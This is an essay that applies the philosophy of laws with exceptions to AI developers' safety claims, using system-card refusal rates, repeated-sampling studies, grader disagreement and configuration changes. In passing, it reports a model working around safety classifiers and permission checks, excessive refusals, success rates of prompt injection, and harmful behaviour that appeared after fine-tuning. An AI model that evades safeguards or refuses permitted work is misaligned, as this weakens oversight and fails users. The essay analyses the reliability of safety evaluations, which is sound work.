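# Should claims about a model's safe behaviour be treated as laws with exceptions?

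## What does a developer claim in saying that a model behaves safely?

A behavioural safety claim is a general statement that an AI model does or does not do something relevant to harm. The standard example is "The model refuses dangerous requests." Developers make such claims when they release a model, and regulators, customers and journalists repeat them. Hardly anyone thinks they hold without exception. People sometimes get models to help with things the models should have refused, and developers publish figures on how often this happens.

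Philosophers of science have long studied similar claims in other fields. Economists say that a rise in demand raises prices, and biologists say that birds fly, though both can name exceptions. Philosophers call such generalisations *ceteris paribus* laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal", or more loosely laws with exceptions. They disagree about whether a claim can still be tested once that phrase is added. The same worry applies to safety claims, because a developer who can count every failure as an exception never has to give up a claim. Whether safety claims are best read as laws of this kind depends first on what developers write and what they have tested.

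### Models, refusals and tests

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete. Because of this randomness, a model can refuse a request on one occasion and answer the same request on another.

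Developers build a model in two stages. They first adjust its weights, the many internal numbers that determine its predictions, using very large collections of text. After this stage, the model may continue a question about poisons as readily as one about cooking. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the aim as behaviour in line with a document of values that the company calls a constitution. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. If refusals of dangerous requests score well, the model becomes more likely to refuse. Developers do not write a rule against answering into the weights, so nothing guarantees a refusal when a request differs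 from those in training.

Refusal is no longer quite the target either. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post of August 2025, describes training that grades the safety of a model's output instead of teaching the model when to refuse. Its example is a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The same words could come from someone planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building explosives. So "dangerous request" needs a definition before anyone can count exceptions, and "refuses" needs one too, because a cautious partial answer may be what the developer wanted.

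In an evaluation, someone sends the model a set of prompts, and a human or automated grader marks each response against a standard. When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, which reports the results of its evaluations and its own judgement of the risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, on the model's capacity to improve AI systems, and on safeguards. Developers do most of the testing themselves, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5.1.

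Even "the model" can mean more than one thing, because developers add safeguards around a model, including classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in these outer safeguards. In tests described in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an outside group that tests for biological misuse, gave OpenAI's model requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request on the task. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses to help with screening evasion" was therefore true, on that test, of one configuration and false of another.

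### What system cards contain

Safety statements in the system cards and release announcements of late 2026 are of three sorts: bare general sentences, measured rates, and verdicts.

A bare general sentence gives no figure and only vague conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5 "refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6". Each sentence compares a model with an older one without giving a failure rate for either. Anthropic's sentence is also narrower than it looks on its own, since it concerns cyber-related test cases in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic adds that Sonnet 5 was more prone to excessive refusals there than Sonnet 4.6.

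A measured rate gives a number for a particular set of cases. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as a web page. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate, meaning the share of cases of a stated kind in which the claimed behaviour does not occur, therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 during internal use and found it working around safety classifiers or permission checks in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". OpenAI's rate covers deliberate attacks, while Anthropic's covers ordinary work by its own staff, so the lower figure does not show that Anthropic's model is safer.

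The choice of test cases can greatly raise or lower a rate. OpenAI built its main benchmark for harmful conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. It also ran the benchmark without the outer safeguards. In another OpenAI test, an automated attacker gets several attempts at the same goal, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help every time. That test scores each series of attempts as a whole, whereas the prompt-injection figure is an average over single queries, and one result can change without the other.

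A verdict is a judgement that a risk is acceptable, or that a model lies above or below some line. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by Mythos 5.1 to be "low rather than very low". No failure rate had crossed a limit; the company cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. For the successor model, Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow it to offer Fable to all users. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the misalignment risk remained low. He also agreed that the model had not reached the company's CB-2 threshold, the point at which a model could replace the rare experts needed for a novel biological or chemical weapon, but he wanted to know what test result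 would have counted as reaching it. If a developer doesn't state the line, even a reader who agrees with the verdict will find it hard to contest on the evidence.

These kinds of statement depend on one another. A developer measures a rate on a fixed set of prompts, under known settings. To reach a verdict about release from that rate, it has to assume that the model will behave in much the same way on requests nobody has typed yet, and it expresses that assumption as an unqualified general statement. In doing so, developers tend to leave out the number of prompts tested and the settings. OpenAI seems aware of the problem. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it expanded the account of its limitations, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

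Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, consider the evidence for the same statements. (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference.) They define a frontier AI safety claim as a published statement about how safe or controllable a very capable general-purpose model is, or how well its makers have reduced its risks to society. The statement must also be one that could well influence public policy, technical standards or purchasing decisions. This depends on how the claim is likely to be used, whatever the intention behind it. A model counts as "frontier" if its training took more computation than a legal threshold (10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act or 10²⁶ in California's SB-53), or if the paper making the claim gives evidence of dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or autonomous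 cyberattack.

The definition depends on whether a claim is descriptive or normative. "The model scores X% on this benchmark" is descriptive, and "the model is safe enough" is normative. The wording does not always show which kind a claim is, so the paper counts a claim as normative if it is used in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to support a deployment decision or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. A measured rate of 94% is therefore descriptive in a table of results, but it has to meet the standard for a verdict once a developer offers it as a reason for release.

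The paper lists five types of claim and what developers typically leave out. In the table below, a red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's training to refuse.

| Type of claim | Example, in paraphrase | Typical gap in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on the HarmBench test | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
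| Alignment reduction | Training on human feedback cuts toxic output by 80% | Reward model and evaluation pipeline |
| Red-team summary | An outside team found no help with weapons of mass destruction above the threshold | Protocol, reason for the threshold |
| Controllability | The training method yields refusals on 99% of jailbreak variants | Jailbreak prompts, scoring rubric |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Precise method, access for independent testers |

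The table does not record how many system cards show each gap, and its complaint about HarmBench fits developers' private test sets better, because HarmBench's prompts are public. The evidence for the general pattern is stronger. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers averaged 40 points out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how far test material overlapped with training material. They call the result an evidential inversion, meaning that the more depends on a claim, the less an outsider can check it. They illustrate this with the April 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview, chosen because disclosure was unusually good. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations, but key parts of the risk assessment remained redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the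 safety results.

Their remedy ties the strength of a claim to the evidence that others can inspect. Authors would list every safety claim with its scope, and would share the prompts, code and scoring rules publicly or, where publication is dangerous, with confidential reviewers. If even confidential review is impossible, authors could mention the claim as background but could not use it to support a conclusion such as "below threshold". The proposal covers who sees the evidence, but not what a general sentence about a model means or how many failures are compatible with it. The older debate about laws is useful for those questions.

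### Laws with exceptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) states the law of demand as the claim that, under perfect competition, an increase in demand for a commodity leads to an increase in its price, provided that the quantity supplied stays constant. A government can still prevent the increase by capping the price. The entry also uses an example from biology, "birds can fly", but penguins, newly hatched chicks and gulls with broken wings cannot. Economists and biologists know about such exceptions and keep using these generalisations with good reason, because they help to predict and explain, and they support counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen in cases that have not arisen. A hospital that buys a language model wants counterfactuals about its behaviour. The model's record of past refusals matters to the hospital mainly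 as a guide to what the model would do if a patient asked for something dangerous tomorrow.

A generalisation can be strict, statistical or hedged. A strict generalisation has the form "all Fs are Gs", in symbols ∀x(Fx → Gx), and a single F that is not G makes it false. A statistical generalisation has the form "the proportion of Fs that are Gs is r", or "is at least r". One counterexample does not make it false, but a long run of cases with a proportion far from r counts against it. A hedged generalisation, or hedged claim, has the form "other things being equal, Fs are Gs", so some exceptions do not make it false.

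A hedged claim such as "birds can fly" can be defensible even when most cases are exceptions, although some philosophers read hedged laws as statements of high probability. Suppose the keepers on an island had clipped the wings of nearly every bird. Most birds there would be unable to fly, but a biologist could still maintain that birds fly, other things being equal, because the clipping accounts for the exceptions. The clipping is an interfering factor, a condition that the claim does not mention and whose presence explains why the claimed behaviour did not occur. Someone who defends a hedged claim against a counterexample has to give an explanation of that kind, rather than just the count that would support a percentage.

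A hedged claim's proviso is the part that specifies which conditions must hold, or leaves them unspecified. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz distinguished two kinds in 2002. A comparative clause requires that other factors stay the same while one thing changes. "Other things being equal, a higher blood alcohol level raises a driver's probability of an accident" compares two situations that differ in alcohol level and are alike in other respects, including whatever the alcohol does not itself affect. An exclusive clause requires that disturbing factors be absent. The claim that planets move in ellipses, other things being equal, holds only where no force except the sun's pulls on them appreciably. Another strong pull would violate this clause even if it stayed constant. The law of demand needs both clauses, since supply must not change and there must be no price caps.

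The distinction between comparative and exclusive clauses separates claims in system cards that look alike. Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 5 refuses more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 is naturally read as comparative, meaning that the newer model will refuse more of the malicious requests when both models get the same requests under the same settings. An experimenter can hold the requests and settings fixed without knowing which of them matter. "The model refuses dangerous requests" makes no comparison with another model. If it is a hedged claim at all, its clause is exclusive, and whoever asserts it has to address which disturbances the clause excludes.

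A developer's claim is clear when its proviso is definite, meaning that it lists the conditions it excludes. Adding a definite proviso to the claim makes it strict again: ∀x((Fx ∧ Cx) → Gx), where C is the condition that none of the listed disturbances is present. "The model refuses every dangerous request that arrives in a single message in English, with the production classifiers on" is a claim of this form, and one answered request of that description refutes it. An indefinite proviso excludes whatever interferes, without a list. "Birds can fly" needs an indefinite proviso, because somebody can think of a further exception to any finite list of injuries, defects and flightless species. Philosophers mostly regard the indefinite cases as the important ones, and in these cases the hedge may leave the claim without content.

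Secrecy blurs the distinction between definite and indefinite provisos in safety claims. A developer may know exactly which prompts it used, in which languages and with which safeguards running, and so could state a definite proviso. If it publishes only the general claim, outsiders cannot list the conditions, and for them the proviso might as well be indefinite. A reader would need many of the missing items in the table above, especially the prompt sets and protocols, to write out the proviso.

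Economists have hedged their statements in this way since at least the 17th century, but the current philosophical debate grew out of three later works, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists in order. Imre Lakatos pointed out in 1970 that some theories rule out an event only if no other factor influences it, which challenged the view that scientists can refute a theory by observing what it rules out. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1983 that many accepted laws, even in physics, are false without the hedge and, with it, cover only the few cases where conditions are right. In 1988 Carl Hempel used the word "provisos" for the assumption, made each time a theory is applied, that no factors are at work beyond those already taken into account. Lakatos and Hempel were concerned with an extra premise in testing, and some later philosophers object to treating that premise as part of the law.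 This difference matters in practice for evaluators. A test of whether a model refuses assumes that the grading software worked, but nobody would include that assumption in the claim that the model refuses. The claim might, however, need to include the condition that the conversation was short.

### An invented case: model M

Suppose a developer sends a model, M, 10,000 dangerous requests, 9,500 in short chats and 500 during long conversations. The developer then counts how many M answers.

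| Setting | Dangerous requests | Answered | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 9,500 | 8 | 0.08% |
| Long conversations | 500 | 12 | 2.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

Read as a strict generalisation, "M refuses dangerous requests" is false, because one answer is enough to refute it and M gave 20. The statistical claim that M answered 0.2% of the requests in this test is true, but it leaves out how much the failure rate varied with conversation length. Long conversations accounted for 5% of the requests and 60% of the failures, so their failure rate was more than 28 times that of short chats.

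The outcome is less clear on the hedged reading. The developer might say that M refuses dangerous requests, other things being equal, and that long conversations interfere. But M refused 488 of the 500 requests in long conversations, so length alone does not stop M from refusing, and the developer would have to explain what else caused the other 12 failures. The developer could instead make the proviso definite and claim only that M refuses all dangerous requests in short chats, but M answered eight of those. These eight may be chance exceptions, which occur without any interfering factor because the model's output is partly random, or they may have a cause that nobody has looked for. The developer cannot tell which from the counts in the table.

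## In what ways do such claims fail in practice?

The developer could send the same requests again to find out whether model M's eight failures in short chats were bad luck. Two recent studies did this with real models. Their results and the latest system cards suggest that people call four different things exceptions. The random choice of words may have produced a bad response on one occasion. Something in the situation, such as a very long conversation, may have interfered with a refusal the model would otherwise have given. Graders may disagree about whether the request was dangerous or the response was a refusal. Or the system that failed may not be the one the claim was about. The qualification "other things being equal" deals well with interference but is unsuitable for the other three.

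### Chance

Fenton-Glynn (2016) argues in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Minutis Rectis Laws* that some exceptions to laws occur when nothing has interfered. On this view, many philosophers of science are mistaken to write as if every law with exceptions were a *ceteris paribus* law.

His example of an ordinary hedged law comes from ecology. The logistic equation gives the growth rate of a population of n animals:

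dn/dt = rn(1 − n/K)

Here r is the growth rate per animal when there is no competition for resources, and K is the largest population the habitat can sustain. Growth slows as the population n approaches K. A cull or a natural disaster breaks the pattern, and the ecologist can identify it as coming from outside the system the equation describes.

The second law of thermodynamics, by contrast, can fail without outside interference. It states that the total entropy of an isolated system, roughly a measure of how evenly its energy has spread out, does not decrease. An ice cube in a sealed glass of hot water therefore melts. But the laws of motion also allow the ice cube to grow and the water to get hotter if the particles have the right positions and velocities, although almost none of the possible arrangements lead to this. Fenton-Glynn calls laws of this sort *minutis rectis*, "the details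 being right". A huge number of particle arrangements can underlie the same temperature and pressure, and the law holds only if the actual arrangement is one of the usual ones. *Typicality and Minutis Rectis Laws* (Wagner, 2020) extends the idea to social science, with Gresham's law (bad money drives out good) as an example.

Fenton-Glynn argues against reading the second law as having an unstated exception for the unusual arrangements. The law would then amount to "entropy does not decrease, except when the particles are arranged so that it does", which is close to empty, and the second law clearly isn't.

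The same reply fails for language models. If M answers a dangerous request because the software happened to pick an unlucky series of words, that pick is the only difference from the occasions when M refused. A developer who excluded unlucky picks would be claiming that M refuses except when the picks lead it to answer, which is true of any model.

Fenton-Glynn argues that if we admit such exceptions, it is strictly doubtful that an ice cube *would* have melted if someone had put it in hot water, since its particles might have had one of the rare arrangements. A hospital faces the same doubt about what its model would do tomorrow. Fenton-Glynn considers three solutions and prefers to treat the law as an approximation to a probabilistic one. He assigns a probability to every detailed state that could underlie the observed one, then adds up the probabilities of the states that lead to the expected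 behaviour. The ice cube is then overwhelmingly likely to melt. It is very unlikely to grow, but growth no longer counts as an exception because the new law gives it a probability.

In physics the choice of probabilities needs a defence. If all arrangements compatible with the present state of the glass count equally, entropy will very probably be higher in the future, as it should be, but it will also very probably have been higher in the past, which is wrong. The philosopher David Albert therefore adds the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy. For a language model the matter is simpler, because the software itself computes the probabilities. For a request c, the chance of failure is

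P(failure | c) = Σ p(x | c), summed over every harmful response x,

where p(x | c) is the probability that the model gives response x. Nobody can list every harmful response, but anyone with access to the model can estimate the sum by sending the request many times.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreaks. They collected 10,000 responses to each request from each model. A grading model scored every response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. For comparison, they also collected one response per request with the randomness turned off, so that the model always picked the most probable word.

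| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try without randomness | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 tries, which is easy to misread as the share of responses that were harmful. If a model fails on a request with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 tries is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. For p = 0.0001 that is 63%, so a request that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 will more likely than not be counted as a failure. The grader's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, at random, would mark about 63% of the requests as failures even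 for a model that never failed. Despite both problems, the results still support Angell and colleagues' modest conclusion that for many requests the probability of a harmful response is low but not zero. A model that received a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, would give one such response a day on average. Trying each request only once can also miss differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied after one try per request but were ten percentage points apart after 10,000.

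In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. A grading model labelled each response a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 runs. Some of this variation came from changes in temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, because Larsen used four temperatures for five runs each. But even among the five runs at the highest temperature, with the settings fixed, the labels changed for 13% to 24% of prompts.

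The labels changed between runs for 5% to 12% of prompts even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable word and chance should play no part. One cause was that the responses differed, probably because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five runs for 73% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. The grader also sometimes gave different labels to identical texts.

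Both studies used small models, so we can infer little about Claude or GPT-6.2 from their rates. But they show that, for at least some requests, one refusal is weak evidence that the model will refuse the next time.

Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rephrasing, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An unlucky wording could be a matter of chance or an interfering factor. In Fenton-Glynn's ecology example, a population of a given size can be spread over its habitat in many ways, and a few of these lead to decline even though there is plenty of food and no cull. Risky wordings are like those rare distributions if they are scattered without any pattern, and then nobody can offer more than a probability. But if somebody can say what the risky wordings have in common, that feature is an interfering factor,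 and a developer can name it in the claim.

### Interference

Long conversations are the clearest example. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly direct a user to a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This is the kind of exception that a defender of a hedged claim needs, because OpenAI named the condition and offered at least the start of an explanation. But it gave no failure rate, so a reader could not tell how large the effect was.

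OpenAI later said that an updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. These percentages are hard to use without the starting rates, because a rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%. The explanation for the failures had also changed. The 2026 tests used conversations in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request, so a model that overlooks them will treat the request as harmless. On that account, failures happen in long conversations because there are more earlier messages to overlook, not because of length itself.

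Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on single requests and in conversations. For the conversations, policy experts described a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played the user. Anthropic ran both kinds of test with and without the claude.ai system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message in Anthropic's consumer app. The production classifiers were off throughout.

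| Area and setting | Acceptable responses to single requests | Conversations acceptable throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) |
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 100% | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety, no system prompt | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) |
| Child safety, claude.ai | 99.98% | 100% |

The two columns come from different tests with different marking standards, so the gap between them isn't due only to conversation length. A conversation also has more chances to fail, since one bad reply is enough. But repeated chance failures alone are unlikely to explain the 60%. If each reply independently had the 0.7% failure rate of the single requests, a conversation would need about 73 replies before its chance of having no bad reply fell to 60%.

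Anthropic's reviewers read the transcripts and found two more specific patterns. The model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. The reviewers did not find these patterns everywhere. Still, "the model relaxed a limit it had set" describes the failure better than "the conversation was long", and a developer can look for it in conversations of any length.

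Language may also interfere with safe behaviour. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and tests single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Its headline figure for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, 94.67% harmless responses, pools all seven languages, so it can't show whether language interferes. If the languages had equal shares, a failure rate of 20% in one and 2.9% in each of the other six would produce the same total. A hospital with many Hindi-speaking patients needs the figure for Hindi alone.

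Developers also increasingly let models work as agents, carrying out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reports that in such settings, without the production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. These results do not show that tools interfere with refusal, because Anthropic compared different models in the same setting. Testing that would require giving the same model the same requests with and without tools.

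OpenAI's experience with an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods is more suggestive. During limited use by staff, OpenAI observed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not caught. It paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Long autonomous work may have disrupted safe behaviour that held up in shorter tests, or the unwanted behaviour may have been rare and the evaluations too small to reveal it. OpenAI concluded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. A model's ability to recognise tests is another reason to expect a mismatch.

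In each of these cases a hedge is useful. "The model refuses, other things being equal" is a reasonable claim about a model that refuses reliably until some identifiable condition disrupts this behaviour, and the claim improves as the developer learns what the condition is.

### Disagreement about what counts

Some reported failures depend on the marking. Larsen had two different models grade the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The graders were Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative of one of the models under test, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both used the same three labels and the same instructions. The share of failures that each found depends on whether partial help counts as one:

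| Grader | Compliance only | Compliance or partial help |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.3% | 19.6% |

The responses are identical in all four cells, yet the highest failure rate is three and a half times the lowest. The graders agreed on 89.1% of responses, but because most responses were plain refusals, two graders assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on 71%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders agreed much less often on the responses that matter most. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one grader labelled as compliance, both did so for only 1,417, or 41%.

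Disagreement about labels also accounts for some of the inconsistency described above. On average across Larsen's four models, 24.9% of prompts changed label over the 20 runs. The figure fell to 17.8% when he counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal, the more lenient marking. The lenient marking removes more than half of the changes, but a substantial number remain under both.

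People can disagree about what counts as "dangerous", just as they can about what counts as refusing. Larsen sorted the prompts by subject with a keyword search and found by far the greatest instability among 112 requests about copyrighted material. Nearly 90% of these were unstable, which he defines as fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreeing. The models complied with them 46% of the time. None of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable. Reproducing a song lyric may infringe copyright, but many people would not call the request dangerous. A developer who shares that view will not count the model's compliance as an exception.

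Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of single requests in one of Anthropic's tests, a worse result than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic found that much of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to decline the explicit request but then give related practical detail in the name of reducing harm. Many of these responses actively discouraged drug use, and a public health worker might have passed some of them. Anthropic still marked them as failures because it grades this test in a "deliberately conservative" way to catch more possible problems. Its newer test for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion, is similarly strict and counts partial assistance towards a harmful outcome as harmful.

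A developer can't resolve this kind of case by adding "other things being equal" to the claim. Nothing interfered with the model when it gave its harm-reduction advice, and it may well give the same advice every time. The dispute is over whether the case falls under the claim at all, which is unclear because the claim lacks a definition.

### A different system

The remaining failures occurred in a system other than the one the developer tested. For example, the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused without its classifiers. SecureBio adds that earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, did refuse when tested without theirs, so anyone who relied on that history would have been wrong about the new model. The updated variants arrived a week after SecureBio's preliminary findings, so the claim that the model refuses without its classifiers was false at the end of October and, on this test,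 true in early November.

Even a change of system prompt can greatly change a model's failure rate. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1's failure rate on single harmful requests fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. Among the four models that Anthropic tested both ways, Fable 5.1 had the highest failure rate without the system prompt and practically tied for the lowest with it. Businesses that build products on the model write their own system prompts or use none, so the claude.ai figure does not apply to their products.

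A new version of a model can behave more or less safely than the last. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests where attackers try to get disallowed help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed on 3.06% of single harmful requests without a system prompt, and Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33%. A product may also keep its name when the model behind it changes. ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, so "ChatGPT refuses" was a claim about a different model on each date.

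Customers can also change a model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one task. This can affect its behaviour on other tasks too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it also gave harmful and hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. A developer's test of the original model would not have revealed this behaviour, because it came from the later training.

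A developer knows which weights, system prompt and classifiers it tested, and can list them in a short, definite proviso to its claim. If it leaves them out and the claim fails for another configuration, such as one with a missing classifier or further fine-tuning, the fault lies in the wording of the claim. A defender of the hedged reading could treat such changes as interference, like the clipping of a bird's wings, but biologists hedge because their list of exceptions is endless.

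### Model M again

Suppose the developer of model M now reruns each of the 20 failed requests 100 times, with the same weights, instructions and settings. For the long conversations, it restores all the earlier messages and has M reply again to the last one. Two graders have read the 20 original responses and agree that each one answers a dangerous request. These checks rule out a disputed label and a changed system, leaving chance and interference as possible explanations for the failures.

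| Failed requests | Reruns of each | Times M answered each | Likely kind of exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from short chats | 100 | At most 2 | Chance |
| 12 from long conversations | 100 | More than 60 | Interference |

The failures on the eight short-chat requests look like bad luck. M refuses each request in at least 98 of 100 reruns, and a few failures are to be expected among 9,500 such requests. The requests may still differ in risk. One that M answers twice is probably somewhat riskier than most, because at the average failure rate of 8 in 9,500 the developer would expect fewer than one answer in all 800 reruns. No hedge explains these failures, though, because the developer can't point to anything that was present when M answered and absent when it refused.

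Bad luck cannot explain M's answers in the 12 long conversations, because M answers these most of the time. Something besides their length is interfering with M's refusals, and it probably affects other long conversations too. If M answers such conversations about 60% of the time, 20 of them would have produced about 12 answers and 8 refusals in the original test. Some of the 488 refusals that the developer recorded in long conversations were therefore probably due to luck, so the developer should rerun those 488 conversations as well.

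Chance also affects the outcome in the long conversations, since M still refuses each of the 12 some of the time. Fenton-Glynn makes the same point about the logistic equation, which can fail because of a cull but also without one. A hedge could cover the interference in M's case, but so far the developer can describe the interfering factor only as whatever makes M answer in these conversations.

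## Does adding "other things being equal" leave the claim with any content?

A developer who makes an exception for "whatever makes M answer" claims only that M refuses dangerous requests except when something makes M answer them, which nobody could disagree with. Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, drew a general dilemma from Hempel's remarks on provisos. Many statements that scientists accept as laws are false if taken literally. But if we protect them with a phrase such as "in the absence of other relevant factors", they no longer state any definite relation, and so they are empty.

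Lange's example is the expansion of heated metal. When the temperature of a bar of length L₀ changes by ΔT, its length is supposed to change by

ΔL = k L₀ ΔT

where k is a constant for that metal. The formula gives the wrong answer if someone is hammering one end of the bar inward. Adding "if nobody is hammering" doesn't repair it, because a rigid casing could also stop the bar from expanding. Nor is all hammering an exception, since soft blows on a slippery surface may only push the bar along. Someone who gives up on the list and excludes all relevant factors has, in Lange's view, done no better than to say that the relation "holds when it holds".

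Read literally, "M refuses dangerous requests" means ∀x(Dx → Rx), where Dx means that x is a dangerous request to M and Rx means that M refuses x. M's 20 answers to such requests refute this claim. The developer can add conditions one at a time. Excluding long conversations removes 12 of the failures, but the other eight look like chance, so M could fail again under the same conditions in which it had just refused. *Ceteris Paribus Hedges* (Strevens 2012) reports that some writers have thought an exact statement of a hedged regularity would have to be infinitely long. If a model picks its words at random, even an infinite list of conditions would not be enough unless it included the picks themselves.

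The developer could instead exclude interference in general. If Ix means that something interferes with M's response to x, the claim becomes

∀x((Dx ∧ ¬Ix) → Rx)

and everything depends on what counts as interference. If the only sign of it is that M answered, then Ix means the same as Dx ∧ ¬Rx, and the claim reduces to ∀x((Dx ∧ Rx) → Rx). In words, M refuses the dangerous requests that it refuses. A model that answered every dangerous request it ever received would satisfy this too.

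Lange admits that Hempel never states the dilemma explicitly, and Earman and Roberts (1999) argue in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* that Hempel had a different problem in mind. In Hempel's main example, two bodies attract each other, and a physicist can state the whole proviso by saying that the total force on each body equals the gravitational pull of the other. The term "total force" covers anything that could push a planet off course. Developers have no such term for everything that could stop a model from refusing, so they can't escape the dilemma in the same way.

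### Knowing interference in advance

Lange thinks that hedged laws have content because the people who use them share an understanding of what counts as interference. His example in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002) is the chemical law that any compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby, which consists of aluminium, oxygen and chromium, is an exception. Chromium atoms replace aluminium atoms at random, so one ruby can have five times as much chromium per gram of oxygen as another. A chemist who hedges the law with "unless the compound is like ruby" can tell that olivine is like ruby without first measuring its proportions, because iron and magnesium swap places in it in much the same way.

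Lange contrasts the chemist with a runner, Jones, who says he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. Jones fails on a good track and in good health, then blames the race being held on the third Sunday in March. He had no standard before the race for what would excuse a failure.

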